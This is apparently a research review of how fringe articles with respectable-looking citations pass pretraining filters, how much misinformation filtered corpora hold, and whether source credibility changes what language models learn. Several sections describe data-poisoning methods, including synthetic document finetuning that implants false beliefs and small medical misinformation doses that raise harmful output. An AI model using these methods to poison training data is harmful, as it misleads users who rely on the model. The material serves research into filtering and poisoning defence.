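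The embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Unless someone splits a longer page into pieces, its score depends only on the opening. A reference list at the end of a long article then has no effect, and only signs of scholarship near the beginning can matter, such as bracketed numbers or a phrase like "in a hospital trial".

The magnetised-water article is short enough for the classifier to process in full, references included. The scores here are illustrative estimates, made without running the classifier. The article would probably earn the first point for its basic information about migraine and the second for touching on blood vessels and clinical trials. The third is doubtful because, although the text is coherent, a rater might withhold the point if it identified the claim as false. A single paragraph without detailed reasoning seems unlikely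 to earn the fourth or fifth.

Suppose the classifier gives the article 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the filter rejects it. If a more encyclopaedic style raised the score to 2.6, it would round to 3 and the filter would admit the article. Suppose the librarian then corrects the article to report that both groups in the hospital trial had the same number of attacks and that magnetised water does not cure migraine. The corrected version has the same subject, length and style, so its score would probably be similar, and the filter might admit both versions or reject both.

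### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone can change such scores. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents to imitate Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia that share an embedding model.

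| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten documents admitted at a threshold of 3 after an original score of 2 or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last column. Its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while the body gives the figures above. The paper's table contains only mean scores, so it doesn't show which is correct. Either figure is substantial because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so letting in another 6% of documents would enlarge it considerably.

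The examples show that the score increases had little to do with content. A customer's account of a pleasant cup of tea with chocolate chips scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which had a heading and called the customer "a user", scored 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu would round to a passing 3. The score for a blogger's invitation to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A teaching exercise on binary code already scored 4.17 and fell slightly to 4.15, so the style helps most on pages that start with low scores. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted documents into 26 subject areas, rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in every one.

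Part of the problem may come from the ratings the classifier learned from. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose original and rewritten versions had especially different scores, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

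The experiment is good evidence that a page can pass a filter because of its presentation. It did not test false claims, and the rewriting model was not allowed to add references. The researchers did not train a language model on the rewritten pages, so the study does not show what a model would learn from them. The rewriting model may have changed some content despite its instructions, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz describe their figures as approximate.

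### Would references alone change a score?

No published experiment appears to have added or removed references while leaving the rest of a document unchanged. The idea that reference lists help fringe documents pass filters is therefore an inference from how classifiers learn and from their known sensitivity to style. It is most plausible for a classifier like LLaMA's, whose good examples were pages that Wikipedia cites. It is much less certain for the *DataComp-LM* classifier, which learned from synthetic instructions and Reddit answers. For FineWeb-Edu, references after the first 512 tokens should make no difference.

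Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing classifiers, without training a new language model. They could prepare four versions of each article: one without references, one with sound references, one with laundered citations, and one with neutral text of the same length in place of the references. The neutral text would control for length, which can change a score on its own. Placing the references near the beginning in some copies and at the end in others would show the effect of the 512-token limit.

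If the versions with and without references score differently, then citations raise or lower the classifier's score. Versions with sound references and versions with laundered citations will probably score almost the same, because the classifier processes only the article, not the works it cites.

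## How much fringe text is in filtered training data?

Researchers have estimated how much misinformation training corpora contain, but apparently nobody has counted how much of it includes references. Misinformation with references may survive filtering at a different rate from misinformation without them. A rambling post with short, repeated lines would fail FineWeb's rules on form, whereas the magnetised-water article narrowly passes the punctuation rule.

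### Counts in three corpora

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) come closest to a general estimate in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages each from unfiltered Common Crawl, from FineWeb and from C4, an older filtered corpus that Google built. Their "ideological harm" category combines health disinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalisation. They separated pages that promote this material from pages that discuss it neutrally, such as an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat.

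| Corpus | Pages promoting ideological harm | Pages discussing it neutrally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Both shares are two to three times as high in the filtered corpora. The filters remove many shopping pages, so news, health and politics make up more of what remains. The shares can therefore rise even if the filters don't select for false claims. If a filter discarded two-thirds of all pages but none of the pseudoscience, the share of pseudoscience would triple.

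Misinformation and bias account for 46% of the promoting pages across the three corpora. If that proportion holds for FineWeb, they make up about 0.3% of its pages.

These figures depend on how well GPT-4 Omni recognised such pages. Two experts labelled 491 test pages, 50 of which promoted ideological harm. The model found 57% of those 50 pages (a recall of 0.57). Its precision was 0.80, so a fifth of the pages it flagged were false alarms. That implies about seven false alarms among the other 441 pages, or 1.6%. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because the model flagged only 0.6% of FineWeb in total. The test pages were unusually hard, since Mendu and colleagues drew them largely from pages that an earlier prompt had flagged as possibly harmful. The test therefore doesn't show whether the true share in FineWeb is above or below 0.6%.

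### A misinformation classifier for FineWeb-Edu

Puduppully (2026), in *FineWeb-Edu Misinformation Classifier*, looked for misinformation that had passed an educational filter. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled about 200,000 FineWeb-Edu documents as benign or as one of five kinds of misinformation. Puduppully then trained two much smaller models, each with 149 million parameters, to reproduce the labels. One assigns a category, and the other only separates misinformation from benign text. The table gives their results on 19,548 documents kept out of training.

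| Category | Test documents | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate denial | 539 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Health misinformation | 1,014 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pseudoscience | 1,618 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Hate and extremism | 226 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Conspiracy and propaganda | 488 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| All misinformation (two-way model) | 3,885 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Misinformation makes up 19.9% of the test documents, but this figure is not an estimate for FineWeb-Edu as a whole, because Puduppully combined random documents with documents from websites known for misinformation, presumably to collect enough examples.

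The precision and recall measure agreement with Llama's labels, since no human labelled the documents. As a check, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 600 of them. Its agreement with Llama on which were misinformation had a kappa of 0.862, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. If respectable references led both models to label a document benign despite a false claim, the classifier would learn to do the same with similar documents.

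### The base-rate problem

The two-way model wrongly flags about 5% of benign documents. Because misinformation is probably much rarer in the corpus than in the test set, most of the documents the model flags there could be benign.

Suppose 1% of FineWeb-Edu is misinformation. Out of 100,000 documents, the classifier would flag 890 of the 1,000 that are misinformation and 4,950 of the 99,000 that are benign. Only about 15% of the 5,840 flagged documents would be misinformation.

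In general, let π be the true share of misinformation, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of documents that the classifier flags is

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and the share of flagged documents that are misinformation is *r*π/*q*.

| True share of misinformation | Share flagged | Flagged documents that are misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21.8% | 82% |
| 5% | 9.2% | 48% |
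| 1% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

Solving the equation for π recovers the true share from the flagged share:

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

With 5.84% of documents flagged, this gives (0.0584 − 0.05)/(0.89 − 0.05) = 0.01, as it should. But when misinformation is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate *f* changes the estimate a lot. The published precision of 0.83 implies that the unrounded rate is nearer 0.045, which raises the estimate to 1.6%. If only 2% of random benign documents are falsely flagged, the estimate is 4.4%. A rate that low is quite possible, since some of the benign test documents may come from the problem websites and be harder to classify. Estimating the share of misinformation in FineWeb-Edu therefore requires measuring the false-alarm rate on a random sample of its documents.

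False alarms may also be concentrated in useful text. Mendu and colleagues trained a similar classifier, and most of the pages it wrongly flagged resembled ones that only reported something harmful. A fringe-text classifier might flag an article debunking magnetised water for the same reason.

The classifier is more useful for finding examples of misinformation than for counting them. If 1% of documents are misinformation, 1,000 random documents will contain about 10 cases, while 1,000 flagged documents will contain about 152. A reader could record how many of the 152 cite respectable works, and then look up those works. This would provide much of the information needed to estimate how much misinformation has references, a count that is still missing. If a fifth of the 152 cited such works, the standard error of that share would be about 3 percentage points. However, the sample would leave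 out the 11% of misinformation that the classifier misses, which may include some of the best-referenced documents.

### What crawlers can collect

Another way to audit a corpus is to check which websites it contains. The *Washington Post* did this for C4 in 2023 and found content tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories. The mix of websites may have changed since then. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) studied robots.txt files, which websites use to request that particular crawlers stay away. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of 3,179 reputable news sites fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 493 misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

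Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. If misinformation sites supply 1% of the pages from these two groups, and a crawl loses 45% of the reputable pages and 5% of the others, the misinformation sites' share rises to 1.7%. The real effect on a corpus is unknown because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, old crawls still contain pages from before the restrictions, and the study covered news sites rather than journals or encyclopaedias.

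Some newer audits look for technical faults instead. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, a 2026 audit of the 26.5 million Slovak documents in Hugging Face's multilingual FineWeb2, uses a language model once to find systematic defects and write tests for them. The tests run on existing metadata, so repeating them on each new version of the corpus takes little compute. But metadata can't show whether a hospital trial found what an article reports.

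### PDFs and preprints

Research papers, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and think-tank reports usually circulate as PDFs, and many have long reference lists. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens made entirely from PDFs. PDFs are only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, but they tend to be long and dense. Hugging Face reasons that documents that took more effort to create usually contain more information. This is plausible on average, but some fringe texts, such as David Irving's books, also took a lot of effort.

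Common Crawl used to cut off files at 1 megabyte, which left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete in one 2023 crawl, compared with about 2% of ordinary web pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million files again and retrieved 162 million. A long paper is therefore more likely to enter this corpus complete, with its references.

Extracting the text can also introduce errors. For scanned pages, Hugging Face used a model that transcribes images. The company warns that such models sometimes invent names, tables or entire pages in ways that are hard to detect, and it tried to filter out the invented text. Reference lists consist largely of names and titles, so a transcription error that the filter misses could turn a correct reference into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

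Baethge and Jergas found that major quotation errors are common in medical journals, so even a PDF corpus without fringe documents would contain many bad citations. Most of these errors presumably distort ordinary claims rather than support fringe ones. A misinformation classifier would be unlikely to flag the articles that contain them.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that its language model Grok writes. FineWeb first appeared more than a year earlier, so only newer corpora can contain Grokipedia, and apparently no published audit shows how much of it they contain. Its articles are long, formal and full of references, which should help them pass filters that favour an encyclopaedic style. Many would add little to a corpus that already includes Wikipedia. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin report that, among nearly 18,000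 articles on much-edited topics, many closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning.

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles within days of its launch. They compared the websites cited in those articles with a list of sources rated by Wikipedia's editors.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
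| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The comparison is biased towards Wikipedia because its editors try to follow their own list. It also leaves out most citations, because the list covers only 880 websites. But ratings from outside Wikipedia give a similar result. By those ratings, Grokipedia had 12,522 citations to websites of very low credibility, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. These made up only 0.03% of its citations, but that was three times the share on Wikipedia.

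Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia in total, and that 19 of its 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. A newer study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), seems to contradict part of this. It compared 1,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's had fewer citations per 1,000 words (21.8, against 34.0 for Wikipedia's). Academic works made up about 10% of Grokipedia's citations and 27% of Wikipedia's. The share of citations to user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

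Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Mehdizadeh and colleagues chose topics with the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, which tend to have many references. They also classified each cited work rather than the website that hosts it. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, so a count of academic websites misses many scholarly books. Grokipedia may also have changed in the eleven months between the two collections.

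Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to users' shared conversations with the chatbot Grok. In the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, the reference for a sentence about a food scandal is a conversation that began with a request to "dig up some dirt". The sentence may well be true, but the reference adds only an earlier answer from the same family of models that wrote the article. If a corpus contained the article without the conversation, a model would train on a formal statement with a numbered reference and nothing to show where the statement came from.

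The number of references is an especially poor guide here. Grokipedia has about 21 citations per 1,000 words in articles of almost any length, while Wikipedia's citation density varies much more between articles. At Grokipedia's rate, the roughly 400 words that FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process would contain eight or nine citations, if text extraction kept the reference numbers.

None of these analyses tested whether the cited sources support Grokipedia's articles. Website ratings can't show this either. If a reputable journal had published the hospital trial cited in the magnetised-water article, it would count as a reliable source even though the article misreports the trial's result.

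## Do models believe a claim more when its source looks credible in training?

If the magnetised-water article gets past the filters, its references may matter again in training, because a model that absorbs more from reliable-looking text could learn more from the article than from a forum post making the same claim. Two experiments have tested this idea, with different results. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models absorbed more from statements that carried the mark of a reliable source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a much larger model on false documents and found that it believed them just as firmly when they mentioned no respectable people or institutions. Neither experiment varied reference lists, so their implications for laundered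 citations are partly inferred.

### Learning to trust a random string

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on questions about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias, so the model could not simply rely on what it had already learned about the person. Separate one-line documents, which they call definitions, linked the aliases to real names. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for its source.

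Suppose the tags are "kelvox" and "mirpud". In the first stage, every kelvox definition is true and every mirpud definition is false. One kelvox definition links the alias xyz to Cleopatra, and another document gives "Queen" as the answer to what xyz did. One mirpud definition links abc to Socrates, but another document gives the United Kingdom as the answer to where abc lived. The model can learn which tag is reliable only by connecting separate documents.

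The second stage consists of definitions for new aliases and new people. All are true, but some carry the kelvox tag and others the mirpud tag. This stage has no questions, so the model gains nothing by treating the tags differently. The researchers then ask it about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The gap was small for questions about traits such as occupation or nationality, and larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. They ran the experiment 20 times, with new tags and aliases each time. This effect is called implicit meta-learning: through ordinary training, a model learns to absorb more from text that carries signs of reliability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains that the model infers how reliable a source is from scattered training documents. It also says that Berglund and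 colleagues found the same effect in 2023.

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. They made a share α of the kelvox definitions true and the same share of the mirpud definitions false. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether the training answers supported them. The difference between how much the model absorbed kelvox and mirpud definitions grew as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed the few false kelvox definitions more than the few true mirpud ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

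### Copying the signs of reliability

A false kelvox definition, like a laundered citation, benefits from the accuracy of other statements with the same mark. Fringe authors who copy the form of reliable work could benefit in the same way, and a small number of them would barely weaken the signal. Suppose a corpus contains 10 million documents with reference lists, and 95% of them are accurate. If fringe authors add 100,000 false ones, the accurate share falls only to 94.1% (9.5 million out of 10.1 million). A model that had learned to trust documents with reference lists would be right almost as often as before.

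But reference lists probably separate true from false far less sharply than the tags did. At α = 0.95, the odds that a statement is true are 19 to 1 under the reliable tag and 1 to 19 under the unreliable one, a ratio of 361. Most text without references is not false, though. If 95% of documents with references are accurate and 90% of those without, the odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1:

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.90/0.10} \approx 2.1$$

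These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would probably give a ratio much nearer 2 than 361. The effect shrank as the tags became less informative, so any effect of references alone may be hard to detect.

The effect also depends on where the tag appears. When the tag came at the end of a definition, after the person's name, the effect disappeared on questions about the name and was weaker on the others. A model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a tag at the end can't influence how it predicts the name. References usually follow the claims they support, as numbers at the end of a sentence or a list at the end of the article. If the result carries over to ordinary documents, a journal's name at the top of the page or a phrase such as "in a hospital trial" would matter more than the reference list.

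Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a third tag that the model had not seen in the first stage. On questions about the name, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain the result, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on both stages together. The model may have mainly learned to discount text with the unreliable tag and otherwise accepted what it was trained on. If so, a fringe text would only need to avoid looking unreliable, and respectable references would add little.

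### Why the tags had an effect

In training, each document produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's weights that would make the document more probable. If the gradients of two documents point in similar directions, training on one also helps with the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the gradient of a definition, *g*<sub>d</sub>, and that of a question about the same alias, *g*<sub>q</sub>:

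$$\cos(g_d, g_q) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_d \rVert\, \lVert g_q \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. After the first stage, the similarity was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one, although the model had not yet trained on either. Training on a new kelvox definition therefore also changed the model's answers to questions about it. The cause of this alignment is less clear. The effect weakened as the researchers processed more documents per update and effectively vanished when they processed the whole training set at once, but the model's general performance also fell.

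They also tested whether the model retrieves the tag when it answers. A simple classifier, given the model's internal activations while it processed a question, could not tell which tag had accompanied the definition. The tag therefore seems to affect learning without being stored with the definition. If respectable references worked this way, a model that later learned a journal was unreliable would not automatically lower its confidence in claims it had already absorbed from it.

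The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models, and an image classifier. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. But all the datasets were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave repeating the experiment with real training text to future work. They warn that common material, such as conspiracy theories, could mislead models in this way by seeming to support claims consistently.

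### 40,000 documents for one false claim

Slocum and colleagues used documents that look much more like text found on the web. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, starts from a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes academic papers, news articles, textbook chapters and other documents set in that world, and revises them. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

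One of the claims is that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence. The description credits this to an invented Dr Elena Marconi and an invented Oxford institute that supposedly analysed 14 million trades. When the researchers later asked the fine-tuned model to improve a trading program, it based its plan on the false claim and cited Marconi and the institute as its research foundation.

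Most of the implanted beliefs were hard to shift. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. Most beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

To test credibility, Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible.

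| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
| --- | --- |
| Well-known, credible people and institutions replace the invented ones | No difference |
| Believable invented people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No difference |
| Plain language replaces technical terms | Somewhat lower on some tests |

Plain language lowered belief most clearly on a test where the model compares a full account of the false world with a full account of the real one. Both accounts are highly technical, so a model trained on plain documents may have had more trouble connecting them with what it had learned. The plain versions also tended to be more generic, and Slocum and colleagues could not say which change lowered belief.

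Other properties of the documents mattered more. In a separate test, the researchers started with poor documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the false world they described, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief rose substantially when the researchers made the documents consistent with each other and when they stated the claim more directly, but much less when they made the documents more realistic.

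With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making the texts more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to apply the claim in other tasks. A fringe article copied across hundreds of websites might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without reasoning from it. A movement with its own journals, textbooks and news sites could make the model more likely to reason from the claim as well.

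### How many documents, and how plausible a claim?

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That would be a tiny part of a 15-trillion-token corpus like FineWeb, but the figures don't transfer directly to pretraining. In fine-tuning the false documents come last, and they made up half of the text in the main experiments, whereas in pretraining they would be scattered among billions of others, many about the same subject.

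The number also depends on how plausible the claim is to begin with. The 24 claims fell into four groups:

- **Events after the model's original training data ends**, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The model has learned nothing that contradicts them.
- **False but conceivable earlier events**, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
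- **Subtle technical falsehoods**, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious falsehoods**, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

By 10,000 documents, the model believed most claims in the two middle groups when asked directly. Egregious claims needed more documents, and the resulting beliefs were more fragile. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

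The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, it explained nearly 60% of the variation on most tests. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

The claim that magnetised water cures migraine is probably a subtle falsehood, since it sounds technical and its conflict with medical knowledge is clear only on closer inspection. A model might need fewer documents to believe a fringe claim about an obscure supplement, because the corpus may contain nothing against it. The claim's references would then have little contrary evidence to outweigh.

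### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
| Sign of credibility | A random tag before the statement | Names, institutions and technical language |
| Where the model could learn what the sign means | First stage of the experiment | Original training |
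| Text per new claim | One line, repeated 10 times | About 40,000 documents |
| Conflict within the fine-tuning text | In the first stage | None intended |

Model size is the least convincing explanation. The effect of the tags grew with size, so a model 25 times as large should have been more sensitive to credibility. Slocum and colleagues also implanted claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models believed the claims at least as much as smaller ones did. But the team did not repeat the credibility test at different sizes, so sensitivity could still change with size.

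The artificial tags probably account for much of the difference. A tag has only one use, and the first stage makes its reliability obvious. The name of a famous university appears in research papers, football reports, advertisements and fringe articles. A model would have to learn from this mixture whether the name predicts anything about a claim, and it may not predict much. The rewritten documents also kept their formal style, except in the plain-language version, so the model may still have had plenty of other signs of credibility after the researchers removed the names.

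It also matters that all 40,000 documents support the claim, so the new text contains no conflict between sources, and the contradicting evidence comes from the model's earlier training. But the lack of conflict can't be the full explanation, because the tags still had an effect in the second stage, where each new alias had a single definition and nothing contradicted it. Conflict was necessary only for the model to learn what the tags meant.

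*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) helps explain why false text is so effective when it all makes the same claim. Suppose half of the documents answer a question correctly and the other half are split equally among *N* wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/*N*. With ten wrong answers, the correct one is ten times as probable as any other, even though the model does not favor true answers. With only one wrong answer, the two are equally probable. Fringe claims are closer to this second case, because their supporters tend to repeat the same wrong answer, while ordinary mistakes vary.

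On a measure that removes this advantage, a model with 86 million parameters still preferred correct answers to random errors, scoring 59.0%, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. The preference depended on the errors being unpredictable. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the measure fell from 5 points above its neutral value to 7 points below when the false answers followed a learnable rule, though the correct answer remained more probable than the particular false one. An internally consistent fringe theory may therefore be harder for a model to reject than a collection of random mistakes, whatever sources it cites.

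The amount of text may be just as important. If the model gave documents without respectable names half the weight of the others, 40,000 of them would count as 20,000, still well above the number at which belief typically emerged. The credibility test could easily miss such a discount on direct questions, where belief was already close to its maximum. It is less likely to have missed one on the comparison of accounts, where more documents kept raising belief, and the names made no difference there either. Repeating the test with about 2,000 documents per claim, some contradicting the others, would better show how models treat fringe claims in a real corpus.

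Until someone does this, the two results are compatible. Models can learn to give more weight to a clear and dependable sign of reliability, but famous names are probably not one, and their influence is small when many documents agree. The influence of reference lists could be anywhere between that of the tags and that of the names.

### A model can recognise false text and still learn from it

Slocum and colleagues also tried a much stronger signal than a missing institution. They began every document with a statement that someone had inserted it into the training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they listed the false parts. Neither warning had much effect on belief, except for the egregious claims. Describing the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan" was no more effective.

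The model could understand these warnings. When the researchers asked whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. The original model also rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them changed its beliefs. Evidently a model can judge a document's credibility correctly when asked and make little use of that judgement while training on it. (Whether better-designed labels could protect a model is a separate question about remedies.)

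Other studies of source trust show that models have learned something about the reputations of sources, but not that they learn less in training from a source with a bad reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models which process both images and text have learned to treat some news outlets as more credible than others. For the eight outlets tested, most of them English-language, the models' preferences correlated with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that is itself contested. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) and several studies surveyed in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examine how models weigh sources named in a prompt.

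### Do models group truthful writers together?

A model might instead respond to a combination of features that reliable texts share. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models use such features to distinguish truth from falsehood without labels. Scientific agencies and reputable newspapers, for example, agree on many facts and write in a similar, formal way. On this account, a model groups such sources into a "truthful persona", infers which persona the text so far fits, and continues accordingly.

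One test of the idea used Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier, given the model's activations as it processed a question, could predict whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. The model had not yet started its answer, so the prediction must have relied on something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

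The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of its answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it, so practice at answering questions was not the cause. Results on a different set of misconceptions gave weaker support, because truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 31%. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may also come from a superficial pattern, since "no" is often the right answer to its questions.

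Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch on arithmetic by imaginary authors to see how such grouping could arise. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so that 3 op 2 might be 5 or 1. When one group of authors was usually right about every operator and another was usually wrong, the model predicted that a new author who had been right about three operators would also be right about the fourth. When the authors were right about different operators, no group was usually right about all of them, and the model's predictions became erratic. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

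A well-referenced fringe article could exploit this kind of generalisation. The magnetised-water article begins with a correct statement about migraine, cites a sound survey for it, and is written like a medical summary. A model that groups authors by such features might place the article with reliable medical writing and treat its headline as equally reliable. This is speculation, as the experiments did not involve references or imitation of truthful authors. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind the truthful persona could be spurious, in which case a fringe author could copy them.

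The persona account fits one of Slocum's results better than another. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true, it did not believe the claim once they removed the instruction. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, separate from its usual truthful one. But if the persona account is right, plain warnings that a document was false should also have marked its source as untruthful, and most of those documents changed the model's beliefs anyway. Perhaps a warning at the top cannot outweigh hundreds of words that read like a normal textbook or news report.

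In the arithmetic experiment, simple classifiers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the tiny model's activations just before it answered, whichever type of author it was imitating. This complicates the notion of belief, because the model had apparently computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do something similar, a model that usually answers correctly could still retain a fringe claim and repeat it only when a question is phrased as a believer would phrase it. A single neutral question about magnetised water would then be a poor test of whether the model had retained such a claim.

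### Small amounts of medical misinformation

A study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, comes closer to the conditions of a real corpus because false text made up only a tiny part of the training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% when the researchers used prompts designed to elicit them. Estimates by Mendu and colleagues imply that about 0.3% of FineWeb's pages promote misinformation or bias, a share 300 times as large, but that material covers many subjects and competes with accurate pages on each of them.

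The result concerns how much false text a model trains on, not how credible the text looks. It also describes a modest increase in harmful output, which is much easier to produce than the stable beliefs Slocum and colleagues tried to implant. So it doesn't contradict their finding that implanting a belief typically takes thousands of documents.

The affected models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, where a few wrong answers on one subject barely change the overall score. Benchmark questions also rarely resemble the leading prompts that bring out a false medical belief. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores alone can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing for misinformation directly.

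Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen a model's answers with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were false alarms. It compares the medical statement itself with the database, so a respectable reference beside the statement should make no difference. However, the screen depends on what the database contains, so a true discovery too new to be included could look much like a fringe claim.

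## What happens to a model's confidence?

No published experiment appears to measure a model's calibration after training on misused citations. Slocum and colleagues came closest when they varied the apparent credibility of false documents, but they measured belief, which doesn't show whether confidence matches accuracy. The effect of such citations on calibration therefore has to be inferred from how prediction training works and from measurements of other kinds of training.

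### Why prediction training fits the corpus

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context a share *q* of the texts say that magnetised water cures migraine, and the rest say that it doesn't. If the model gives the first statement a probability *p*, its average loss and the slope of that loss are

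$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. The formula does not depend on whether the water works. If 30% of the texts assert the cure, the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.3.

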